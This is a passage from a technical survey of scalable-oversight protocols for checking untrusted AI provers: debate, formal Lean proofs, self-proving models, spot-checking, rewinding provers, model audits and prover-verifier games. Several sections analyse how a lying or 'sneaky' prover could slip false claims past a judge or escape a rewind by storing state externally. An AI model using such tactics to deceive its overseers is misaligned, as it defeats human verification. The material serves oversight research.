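Checking an untrusted claim this way is older than AI debate. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson asked how many random queries a verifier needs if a prover has told it the whole input and may be lying. This number is equal to the fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor.

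### Three arguments

How much Bob's sampling saves depends on the argument:

| Alice's argument | Fewest lies that can make it false | Bob's chance of hitting a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers are in favour | one sixth of all papers | 1/4 |
| 50 of 99 papers are in favour | 1 paper | 1/50 |
| All $q$ steps of a chain hold | 1 step | $1/q$ |

When the majority is 50 papers out of 99, one false entry overturns it, and Bob can't be sure of finding that entry without checking all 50. In the chain, he has to check every step, so sampling doesn't reduce his work. The claim that a contract has no flaw is a chain, because every passage has to be right. The argument that $N$ is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor is also a chain. With $\rho$ set to 4, Alice would lose as soon as she made either argument.

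A denial can be much easier to check. If Alice says that a chain fails at step 7, that step is the only sensitive block, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob can check it directly. So the protocol can easily confirm that a contract has a particular flaw, but it can't easily confirm that the contract has none.

The default argument is also a chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that anyone can split a computation of $T$ steps into two halves, both of which have to be correct, and repeat this $\log_2 T$ times, which makes $q$ and $\rho$ both 2. A million steps give about 20 levels, and $2^{20}$ is again about a million. To save anything, Alice has to find a different argument with some redundancy.

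### What the search costs

If Alice's answer is false, the current claim stays false from one level to the next with probability at least $1/\rho$, so she loses the debate with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Suppose she splits each claim into 99 subclaims, over three levels, with $\rho = 4$. Then the two search costs are

$$\rho^d = 4^3 = 64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad q^d = 99^3 = 970{,}299.$$

The larger figure is the number of claims at the bottom of the full tree. The smaller one indicates roughly how many debates Bob needs, since a liar loses at least one debate in 64 on average. A person answers one question in each debate. Bob needs 293 debates to catch the liar with 99% probability, and 878 to reduce her chance of escape to one in a million.

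Alice has more to do, since she answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels in every debate. Over 293 debates, that is about 87,000 answers, or fewer if she reuses some. This is still less than a tenth of the full tree, and the advantage grows with every level. If the argument had 50 of 99 papers in favour at each step, $\rho^d$ would be 125,000, and catching a liar with 99% probability would take about 576,000 debates.

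Doubly-efficient debate requires asking a person only one question here, but the debaters have to work through the whole tree. Under the new protocol, people answer a few hundred more questions and the debaters avoid most of that work.

### Honest on this question

Suppose Alice has an argument with sensitivity at most $\rho$ at every step and can answer all its subclaims. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for her, because it wins with certainty whatever Bob does. Bob's prescribed sampling works against every possible Alice, whereas the Bob in the earlier theorem had to be tailored to a particular Alice. In a single debate, a Bob who knew the flaw in Alice's argument could do better than sample. But after enough repetitions, sampling wins almost every time, so he has almost nothing to gain by departing from it.

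The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately. A model that lies on one question in a million faces the same risk on that question as a model that always lies, provided someone holds the debates. Prover–estimator debate, by contrast, needs a larger Bob when lies are rarer.

But honesty is the best strategy only where Alice has a stable argument. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption and $\rho$ is 4. The right answer is yes, but if Alice reports the true count, she loses at once. In a one-level debate she does better by claiming that 66 papers support it. Sixteen of these claims are lies, and Bob picks one of them with probability 16/66, or 24%. If she instead gives the wrong answer and claims that 66 papers don't support the assumption, 17 are lies and the probability is 26%. The wrong answer is therefore almost as good for her as the right one, and the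 honest argument is the worst of the three choices. In repeated debates she loses with all three, so the judge can't conclude from her loss that the opposite answer is correct.

For an honest Alice to be certain of winning, the person at the end must also never contradict her. If the verdict differs from her prediction in 1% of debates, she has only about a 5% chance of winning 293 debates in a row. The judge would have to count her defeats instead. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of debates and a liar at least 2.5%, and telling the two apart with 99% reliability takes about 1,500 debates. With six levels, a liar can keep Bob's chance of reaching a lie down to about one in 4,096, an effect that errors of 1% would obscure.

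Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy than when it is a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible because Bob's best play no longer changes whenever Alice's does, but they report no training experiments. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) stress that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to find it. They model debaters who don't know at first how the judge decides and learn only from one verdict per debate. In some of the problems they construct, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

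In this kind of learning, wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For every constant $m$ above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most $m$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs $k$ times, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to $mk$. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can fall to the rate of wrong feedback. These problems are worst cases for debate in general, so they don't show that training would fail under the rules of Li and colleagues.

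### Why other protocols can't do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the overhead of order $\rho^d$ is unavoidable if the parties can only query human judgement. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into one checker, which sees Alice's entire tree of subclaims, can talk to her without limit, and can make at most $m$ queries to human judgement.

Suppose every step in the tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$. Whichever claims at the bottom the checker tends to ask about, some set of them can reverse the final answer and yet has little chance of coming up. To find this set, the proof uses the block weights $w_B$ that describe how to hide a lie. If the checker gave every such block a large share of its questions, it would need more questions than it has. Sensitivities multiply from one level to the next, a property that Kulkarni and Tal also use for functions composed with themselves,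 so the checker hits the hidden set with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$. Alice can send the same messages whether or not the verdicts in this set are reversed. The checker's probability of accepting therefore changes by at most $m\rho^{-d}$, although the right answer has changed. If it is to be right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in both cases, it needs

$$m \;\ge\; (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d .$$

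With $\rho = 4$, three levels and 99% reliability, this means at least 63 questions. The protocol's 293 is less than five times that.

The bound still holds for longer conversations. Aaronson mentions a similar result by Raz and colleagues for a single prover, where the required number of queries is the same for any number of rounds. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the bound, because Bob's own predictions of human judgement also count as queries.

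The theorem applies to every such tree, not just a few unfavourable ones, but it assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. If they were all the same, one answer would settle them all. Alice may also have a second, less sensitive argument for the same claim, which would take less work to check.

A protocol that accepts more sensitive arguments with fewer resources would have to use something the theorem leaves out, such as the inner structure of human judgement. The proof of IP = PSPACE relies on looking inside the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They are more hopeful about a weaker departure from treating judgement as a black box.

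The other candidate is what the debaters can and can't work out, since the theorem lets Alice use any strategy, however much computing power it takes. In the discussion of the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes described a protocol, which nobody has yet worked out, that would accept a long, fragile argument if the debaters understood the subject well enough to quickly tell which branch contained any flaw. Mathematicians can do this for a proposed lemma about primality tests, but not when the question is whether an interval contains a factor.

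### True arguments that the rules exclude

For now, an honest Alice loses if her only argument is delicate. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because one should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if a single judgement is wrong. This suspicion is justified when judgements are noisy. If a person judges each of 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 100 judgements are right only 37% of the time. Even checking every step wouldn't establish the conclusion, so refusing the argument loses little.

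Their reply is less convincing when people judge each step almost perfectly. At 99.99% reliability per step, all 100 verdicts are right 99% of the time, so a patient reader could trust the conclusion. The argument's sensitivity is still 100 because it depends only on how the rule combines the answers, so the protocol treats near-certain answers the same way as guesses.

Some of these chains are mathematical, and a proof checker such as Lean can shorten them. If 57 steps of a 60-step argument can be written as formal mathematics, the checker verifies those, and people have to judge only the other three steps and whether the formal statement means what Alice says it means. The sensitivity falls from 60 to 4. This would be a complete solution if every delicate argument were mathematical and all others rested on plenty of noisy evidence, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an optimistic hope.

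The flawless contract fits neither description. Its passages can't be turned into formal mathematics, and a hundred sound passages are no evidence that the next one is sound. Barnes gives the example of translating from a language for which the model had no parallel texts. The model may know the right translation without having a compact and stable argument for it. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist by debating questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, and the honest one would then have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

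## Can a single untrusted prover be checked without an opponent?

A single untrusted prover can be checked without an opponent when people can state its claim formally, and mathematicians and programmers already rely on this. The prover writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

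Checking the 17 million lines did not require anyone to read them all or decide whether Claude was honest. In this kind of proof, the prover sends a single message and the verifier uses no randomness. If the kernel has no bugs, it never accepts a false theorem, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Completeness is the hard part, because someone has to find the proof and write out every step.

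### What remains to trust

People still have to trust the checking software. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, so an untrusted author could try to tamper with the check. In June 2026, Lean's developers launched Comparator, a tool that runs a submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it and checks it again independently. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Michael Rubinstein's own computer checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof. They confirmed both the original proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

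People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. Only a few lines are needed to state that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. To check the statement, a mathematician has to read those lines and the definitions behind them, but doesn't need to read a proof.

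Skipping this step is risky. In April 2025, Logan (2025) announced on a Lean forum a formalization of the Riemann hypothesis that compiled with no gaps, and invited others to break it. The hypothesis stayed open for another 19 months. A file can compile and still prove something other than the claimed theorem, for instance if it adds an unproved axiom or gives a familiar name to a different definition.

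Choosing the right statement to prove is harder for software because "secure" has no single definition. Anthropic (2026) reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, by contrast, took 20 person-years of human work. One of Claude's results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that return the wrong result without crashing.

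### Models that prove their own answers

The kernel can check any formal theorem, but many questions allow a much simpler verifier. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier $V$ hand-written for that kind of question. For every question, every wrong answer and every prover, $V$ accepts with probability at most $s$. This guarantee depends only on $V$, so nothing that happens to the model in training can weaken it.

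The model itself only has a guarantee on average. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, a model $P$ is *β-self-proving* when

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P(x)}[\,V \text{ accepts } P\text{'s proof of } y\,]\;\ge\;\beta .$$

Such a model answers at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of questions correctly. Amit and colleagues don't require completeness on every question, because a trained model will never match an ideal honest prover perfectly.

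Their experiments use the greatest common divisor. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and gives the integers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that $-1\cdot 84 + 3\cdot 30 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 6. If the model claimed 3 instead, no pair of integers would pass the check, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so $s$ is 0.

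Amit and colleagues tried several ways of training. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates proofs that the verifier has accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs and learns from those that the verifier accepts, which works only if it already succeeds now and then. *Annotated* transcript learning adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the examples. The models had 6.3 million parameters, and the researchers tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

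| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the model's answers, although about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. An accepted answer is certain to be correct, but a rejection is almost no evidence that this model's answer is wrong. Annotation considerably reduced the rejection of correct answers. The annotated models also proved more answers than they could have if they had run Euclid's algorithm for only as many steps as the examples contained. Reinforcement learning helped too, but took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the imitation methods.

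Accepted proofs for a model to imitate can be hard to collect. A trainer can get around this by choosing the proof first and building the question around it. For example, finding the prime factors of $p-1$ for a large prime $p$ is generally hard, but a trainer can multiply known primes, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. Questions made this way may differ from the ones users ask, so the model may fail to prove its answers to users' questions, but it still can't get a wrong answer accepted. The method of Amit and colleagues also requires a separate model for every kind of question.

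### Spot-checking human judgement

When an answer depends on human judgement, the verifier has to ask people questions. Barbara and colleagues proved that for some computations, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of steps. This holds even if the verifier can run for longer than the original computation and read a proof that is longer still.

These computations take a lot of work to check because changing one oracle answer can reverse the result. Chen and colleagues exclude them by considering only *ε-robust* computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change.

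Suppose a report passes if a reader finds at least 600 of its 1,000 passages sound, but the reader would find only 390 sound. To make the report pass, a prover must give at least 210 false verdicts, or 21% of the list. The verifier picks passages at random and asks the reader about each. Ten checks all miss the false verdicts about 9% of the time, and 59 checks all miss them less than once in a million. The verifier must also check that the listed verdicts add up to a pass. Adding them up is an ordinary computation without a black box, so the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE work again.

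An honest prover that predicts the reader wrongly 1% of the time would pass all 59 checks only 55% of the time. If the verifier instead made 100 checks and allowed up to five mismatches, it would reject this prover about once in 2,000 times and accept the liar less than once in 100,000.

Checking the long contract from Chen and colleagues' introduction isn't a robust computation, because one flawed passage decides the result. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust, and leave a theory of this for later work. Asking more people doesn't make sampling worthwhile for the contract. With 11 readers for each of 1,000 passages, changing six of the 11,000 verdicts, all on one passage, still reverses the result, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 5/11,000. The simplest of the protocols makes $2/\varepsilon$ checks, or at least 4,400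 questions, while a single reader could go through the whole contract in 1,000. The extra readers protect against careless verdicts, but sampling saves work only if many different passages would have to change before the conclusion does.

The condition is closely related to the one Li and colleagues use, because an $\varepsilon$-robust computation has fractional block sensitivity at most $1/\varepsilon$. However, the prover here carries out the entire computation and predicts every verdict in it, while Li and colleagues' Alice answers only the subclaims that come up.

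### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In many tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers. In a literature review, for example, a reader might first decide which of 500 studies are relevant and then judge the quality of each relevant one. To identify the 17th relevant study and check its quality verdict, the verifier needs the relevance verdicts that came before, and there are too many for it to check them all.

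A liar can exploit this. Suppose the 17th relevant study is really number 38, and the liar's conclusion depends on a false verdict about it. When the verifier asks about the 17th relevant study, the liar claims that an earlier relevant study is irrelevant, which makes number 40 the 17th, and gives a true verdict about number 40. The available tools for checking such a step guarantee only that *some* list of relevance verdicts close to the true one leads to number 40. The liar can use a different list for every question and so never has to show a false verdict.

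Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a *checksum* of the questions and answers at each stage before the checking starts. A checksum is a string computed from the list with an error-correcting code. The simplest is a parity bit, which records whether the number of yes verdicts is odd or even, so two lists that differ in one verdict have different parities. Longer checksums distinguish lists that differ in more places, so only one list near the truth fits the checksum. The prover's later replies must all agree with that list. This works against provers with unlimited computing power because it relies on counting differences, not on a computation being hard.

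### What the protocols cost

Chen and colleagues prove four results. In the table, $\ell$ is the number of questions in the full computation, $D$ the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, $d$ the number of stages in which later questions depend on earlier answers, and $n$ the length of the input. The figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the extra repetitions needed for a smaller error.

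| Setting | Later questions may depend on earlier answers | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust computation | no | every prover | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n$ |
| ε-robust computation | yes | every prover | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ |
| ε-robust computation | yes | provers with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ |
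| Low-degree oracle | yes | provers with limited computing power | 1 | $n$ |

For a computation with a million questions, a depth of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $1/\varepsilon$ in the first row is 10 but $\varepsilon\ell D$ is ten million. The protocol saves a great deal of human judgement but little or no machine time, so it is worth using when people are the main expense.

The third protocol also saves machine time by having the prover commit to its list of questions and answers with a cryptographic hash, then open only the entries that the verifier picks at random. As in the colouring example, a prover with enough computing power could change its entries after seeing the verifier's choice, so the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

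The last protocol doesn't require the computation to be robust, but it makes the strong assumption that the answers of the oracle $O$ come from a low-degree polynomial, which can also be evaluated at points other than the real questions. The prover commits to one polynomial $G$ that encodes its questions and another, $F$, that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point $u$ and queries the oracle once to check whether $F(u) = O(G(u))$. If any answer is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a few points. With a million questions and an oracle polynomial of degree 10, they agree at no more than ten million of the roughly $10^{38}$ possible 128-bit points.

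Human judgement is undefined at these in-between points, as with the passage whose first bit is 57. A database can be used instead, because anyone can extend its entries to a polynomial, which has a value at every point. But computing the value at a random point generally requires combining all the entries, so the verifier's single question may take a lot of computation to answer unless someone it trusts has already done this work.

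### Resetting the prover

If the prover is a model running on the verifier's own machine, the verifier can also rewind it. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the prover first works out its whole list of answers without sending it. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state, asks about one entry, and restores the snapshot before asking about the next. The restored prover has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its replies to them, and all the replies in effect come from one fixed list.

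Resetting therefore replaces the hash, so cryptography is unnecessary. Guan and colleagues think this matters because AI is bringing more scrutiny to the assumptions behind cryptography. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review when they wrote, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain search problems take. If those results hold, another algorithm from the same month would speed up an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

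Their protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It needs a number of questions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, even when later questions depend on earlier answers. After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier spends time roughly proportional to $n + m + 1/\varepsilon$ on each input, where $m$ is the length of the output. However, soundness fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. For example, an AI agent that can write to a file or send messages to another machine could record earlier questions there.

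Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the kind of judge used in the 2018 debate experiment, an image classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. Their computation showed it many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. On the typical image the result could survive about 31% wrong answers. To push the chance of missing every lie below $2^{-41}$, the verifier needs

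$$t \;\ge\; \frac{41\ln 2}{-\ln(1-0.31)} \;\approx\; 77$$

checks. The median in the experiment was between 74 and 80, whether the vote had 256 answers or 67 million. At the largest size the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

The experiment measured resource use with honest provers, so only the theorem supports the protocol's guarantee against dishonest ones. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was robust, and they acknowledge that for a simple vote the verifier could have sampled about as many answers without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a vote. The measured times also leave out the time needed to restore a large model before every question.

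In all these protocols, the verifier has full instructions for the task and lacks only the time to follow them. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write such instructions, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Proving something about a whole model

A developer may want to convince an auditor of a claim about a whole model, such as how often it gives harmful answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives protocols for such claims, with the developer as the untrusted prover.

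Suppose the developer claims a rate of 3% and the auditor wants to detect a true rate of 5%, a gap $g$ of 0.02. The simplest protocol is again a spot check. The auditor draws about $1/g^2 = 2{,}500$ inputs, the developer runs the model on them and reports which answers were harmful, and the auditor re-evaluates 150 of the answers, chosen at random. If the true rate is 5%, the developer has to falsify about 2% of the reports to match the claim, and the auditor finds a false report 95% of the time. In general, the number of evaluations the auditor must do grows with $1/g$ instead of $1/g^2$, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol for this problem can do better. The auditor still has to collect all 2,500 inputs when they come from real use. If a program generates them from random seeds, the auditor's share of the work of obtaining them also falls to the order of $1/g$.

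The two sides may also disagree honestly about what counts as harmful. If their evaluators give different verdicts on a share $\kappa$ of inputs, the protocol works only when $g$ is larger than $2\kappa$, and the number of evaluations the auditor needs grows with $g/(g-2\kappa)^2$. In the example, disagreement on 0.5% of inputs raises this ratio from 50 to 200, and at 1% the guarantee disappears. With disagreement on 10% of inputs, the auditor can only expose claims that are wrong by more than 20 percentage points. This seriously limits the protocol for judgements about safety or ethics, where people often disagree.

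A guarantee about an average rate also gives little information about rare behaviour. To detect something a model does once in 100,000 answers, the auditor needs on the order of 100,000 evaluations, about as many as it would need without the developer's help.

Developers might not want to take part in a separate conversation with every auditor. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a certificate that a developer can publish once and each user can check against their own data. It covers training algorithms that make $k$ statistical queries to the data, each depending on the previous answers. Running such an algorithm requires data that grows with $\sqrt{k}$. The certificate lists the answers, so the user knows all the queries in advance and needs data that grows only with $\log k$. For a million queries, $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000 and $\ln k$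 is about 14. If the check succeeds, the model is a valid result of the algorithm for that user's data, even if the developer trained on different data. For algorithms that use randomness, the certificate is sound only against provers with limited computing power. It also doesn't protect against an algorithm that tends to produce badly behaved models.

A second prover allows much more precise claims. Suppose two models predict how proteins interact, one wrong on two inputs in a million and the other on three, and testing a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. An auditor who tests random inputs would need millions of experiments to see which model is better. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) reduces this to a single experiment if two competing provers help and at least one of them is honest.

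The provers help the auditor draw a random sample of the inputs on which the models disagree, and the auditor can confirm that the sample is fair. Each prover then reports what it claims is the correct result for each sampled input. If their reports differ, the auditor runs one of the disputed experiments and from then on uses the reports of the prover who was right. For yes-or-no errors on uniformly distributed inputs, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the auditor chooses. With a single prover, the auditor would need the correct result for almost every possible input.

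This precision can require a lot of work from the provers. If they know nothing about the models beforehand, the number of queries even the honest one needs may grow exponentially with the length of the input. For scale, a 100-bit input has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible values. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol can avoid this exponential growth. They also give a case where the provers can work efficiently because they already know which few input bits the models depend on.

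## When does a game between a trained prover and a trained verifier yield a sound verifier?

Amit and colleagues wrote the verifier for their self-proving models by hand, so its soundness didn't depend on training. For many questions, such as whether a program satisfies a loosely worded request, nobody can write such a verifier. A developer can train a second model to judge the answers, but no theorem guarantees that a trained verifier is sound. It has learned to accept whatever resembles the correct answers in its training data, so a prover may find a wrong answer that it accepts. Training the verifier against a prover that searches for such answers might remove this weakness.

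Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked which games of this kind lead to a sound verifier. The prover sees a yes-or-no question $x$ and sends one message $z$. The verifier sees both and states a probability $v(x,z)$ that the answer is yes. If $y$ is the right answer, the two networks minimise

$$\mathcal L_V=\mathbb E\big[-\log \Pr(\text{verifier answers } y)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_P=\mathbb E\big[-\log v(x,z)\big].$$

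The verifier scores best when its answer is correct, and the prover scores best when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. Their objectives align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

### Who commits first

Whether the game yields a sound verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. A playing card illustrates the paper's smallest example. The card is red or black with equal probability, and the verifier has to decide whether it is red. The prover is given the colour and is rewarded when the verifier answers "red". It can either always show the card or always leave it face down, but it can't make a black card look red.

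Suppose the prover commits first. If it always shows the card, the verifier learns to say "red" with a probability of, say, 99% for a red card and 1% for a black one. If it always leaves the card face down, the verifier can do no better than 50%. With logarithms to base 2, the prover's average loss is

$$\tfrac12(-\log_2 0.99)+\tfrac12(-\log_2 0.01)\approx 3.3 \quad\text{or}\quad -\log_2 0.5 = 1.$$

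The prover therefore leaves the card face down, and the verifier learns nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure *flood-the-zone*, after the disinformation tactic. It depends on the logarithm. The verifier says "red" half the time on average whether or not the prover turns the card over, but the logarithm heavily penalises near-certain rejection.

Now suppose the verifier commits first, to 99% if it sees a red card and 1% in every other case. The prover's loss is 6.6 if it leaves the card face down and still 3.3 if it shows it, so it shows the card. A more lenient verifier that commits to 50% for a face-down card does worse, because the prover will leave every card face down. When the verifier moves first, the prover chooses its best reply to the verifier's rule, so the verifier can keep its own loss low only with a rule that the prover can't exploit.

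The verifier must also commit before it knows the question. Otherwise it could pick the rule "always say yes" for a question whose answer is yes, without learning to check anything. These are the main cases:

| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits, then the prover and the question follow in either order | yes | – |
| Both commit at once, then the question follows | no | the verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
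| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question | no | the prover sends uninformative messages |
| The question comes before the verifier commits | no | the verifier adopts a constant answer |

For the verifier-first game, Anil and colleagues prove that reaching an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. They assume that at least one available verifier is complete and sound without error, so its loss is zero. If the prover's best reply fools some other verifier on even one question that can come up, that verifier's loss is above zero, and switching to the error-free verifier would lower it.

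### Attacking a frozen verifier

The 2021 experiments used tiny networks. In one task, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels contained a single plus sign, and the prover argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only parts of the grid, and the prover's message could direct it to a spot. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that most resembled a blue plus.

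Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. They did this because the verifier's accuracy during training might have depended on some giveaway in that particular prover's messages. The frozen verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and about 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier that had been trained with an always-helpful prover accepted all of them.

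These figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The researchers trained for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game because finding a verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation, then used the attacks to test whether the result was also a verifier-first equilibrium. They note that a false message the verifier would accept may still exist but be hard to find.

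### A theorem for written solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapts the game to language models that write out solutions to problems. The verifier gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. The prover plays one of two roles, chosen at random. The *helpful prover* $h$ earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the *sneaky prover* $s$ earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

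Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier's reward is

$$R_V=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is zero only if the score equals $c$. The prover's reward is

$$R_P=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[r\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[r\big(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x))\big)\big].$$

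The second argument of $r$ is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. $r$ must be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and among those that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score. For example, $r$ could equal the verifier's score for a solution that fits and $-1$ for one that doesn't.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that a verifier and a helpful prover belong to a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

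- *Completeness*: for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution, and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- *Soundness*: the verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0, whichever prover wrote it.

An equilibrium must be sound for the same reason as in the 2021 game. If the verifier gave even one wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would exploit this, and the verifier would do better by switching to a stricter rule. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the result to a game where a separate model rewrites the solver's solution and must also stay faithful to it.

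### What real training lacks

The theorem lets the prover be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, so its best response includes the most convincing wrong solution, if any would fool the verifier. A language model samples its output at random and can represent only some of these functions. A verifier that withstands one sneaky model may therefore fail against a larger model or one trained for longer. Kirchner and colleagues say they can test only a limited set of attacks.

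The theorem also allows the verifier to be any function, including one with the correct verdicts built in. The proof needs such a function because it relies on the verifier's loss being exactly zero. But these games are meant to help a verifier that is too weak for the task. If no network of the verifier's size can judge every solution correctly, even with help, the theorem doesn't describe the equilibrium. *Trust but Verify* (2026) ran a related protocol with language models not trained for it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, the verifier's verdicts were hardly better than chance, which the paper attributes to a lack of subject knowledge.

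Both rewards also depend on $c(x,z)$, so training requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems and had a program compare each final answer with the correct one. For problems that nobody can solve, a developer has to hope that the verifier's skill carries over from the training problems. Since $c$ depends only on the final answer, even a verifier that is perfectly sound in this sense may accept a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

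Gradient training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium, even with known answers and a capable enough verifier. For the card problem, Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to the good protocol if both players learn at the same time and the verifier learns much faster than the prover. No such result exists for language models. Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier and the prover in turn and aim for an approximate, local equilibrium. In their experiments, training with the reward closest to the theorem's conditions worked less well than training with one that violated them.

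### Verifiers that make mistakes

Hammond and Adam-Day studied what happens to the 2021 result when the verifier can make errors. Let $\epsilon_c$ be its probability of rejecting a true claim and $\epsilon_s$ its probability of accepting a false one, each on the question where that error is most likely. They call a protocol *valid* if the two add up to less than 1, in which case repetition can reduce both errors. With errors allowed, the valid protocols are no longer exactly the equilibria of the game.

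In their example, a verifier accepts every true claim, and no prover can get a false one accepted more than 5/8 of the time. The protocol is valid, but it isn't an equilibrium if the current prover gets false claims accepted only 3/8 of the time and could do better by changing its messages. The verifier's guarantee still holds, because the 5/8 bound applies to every prover.

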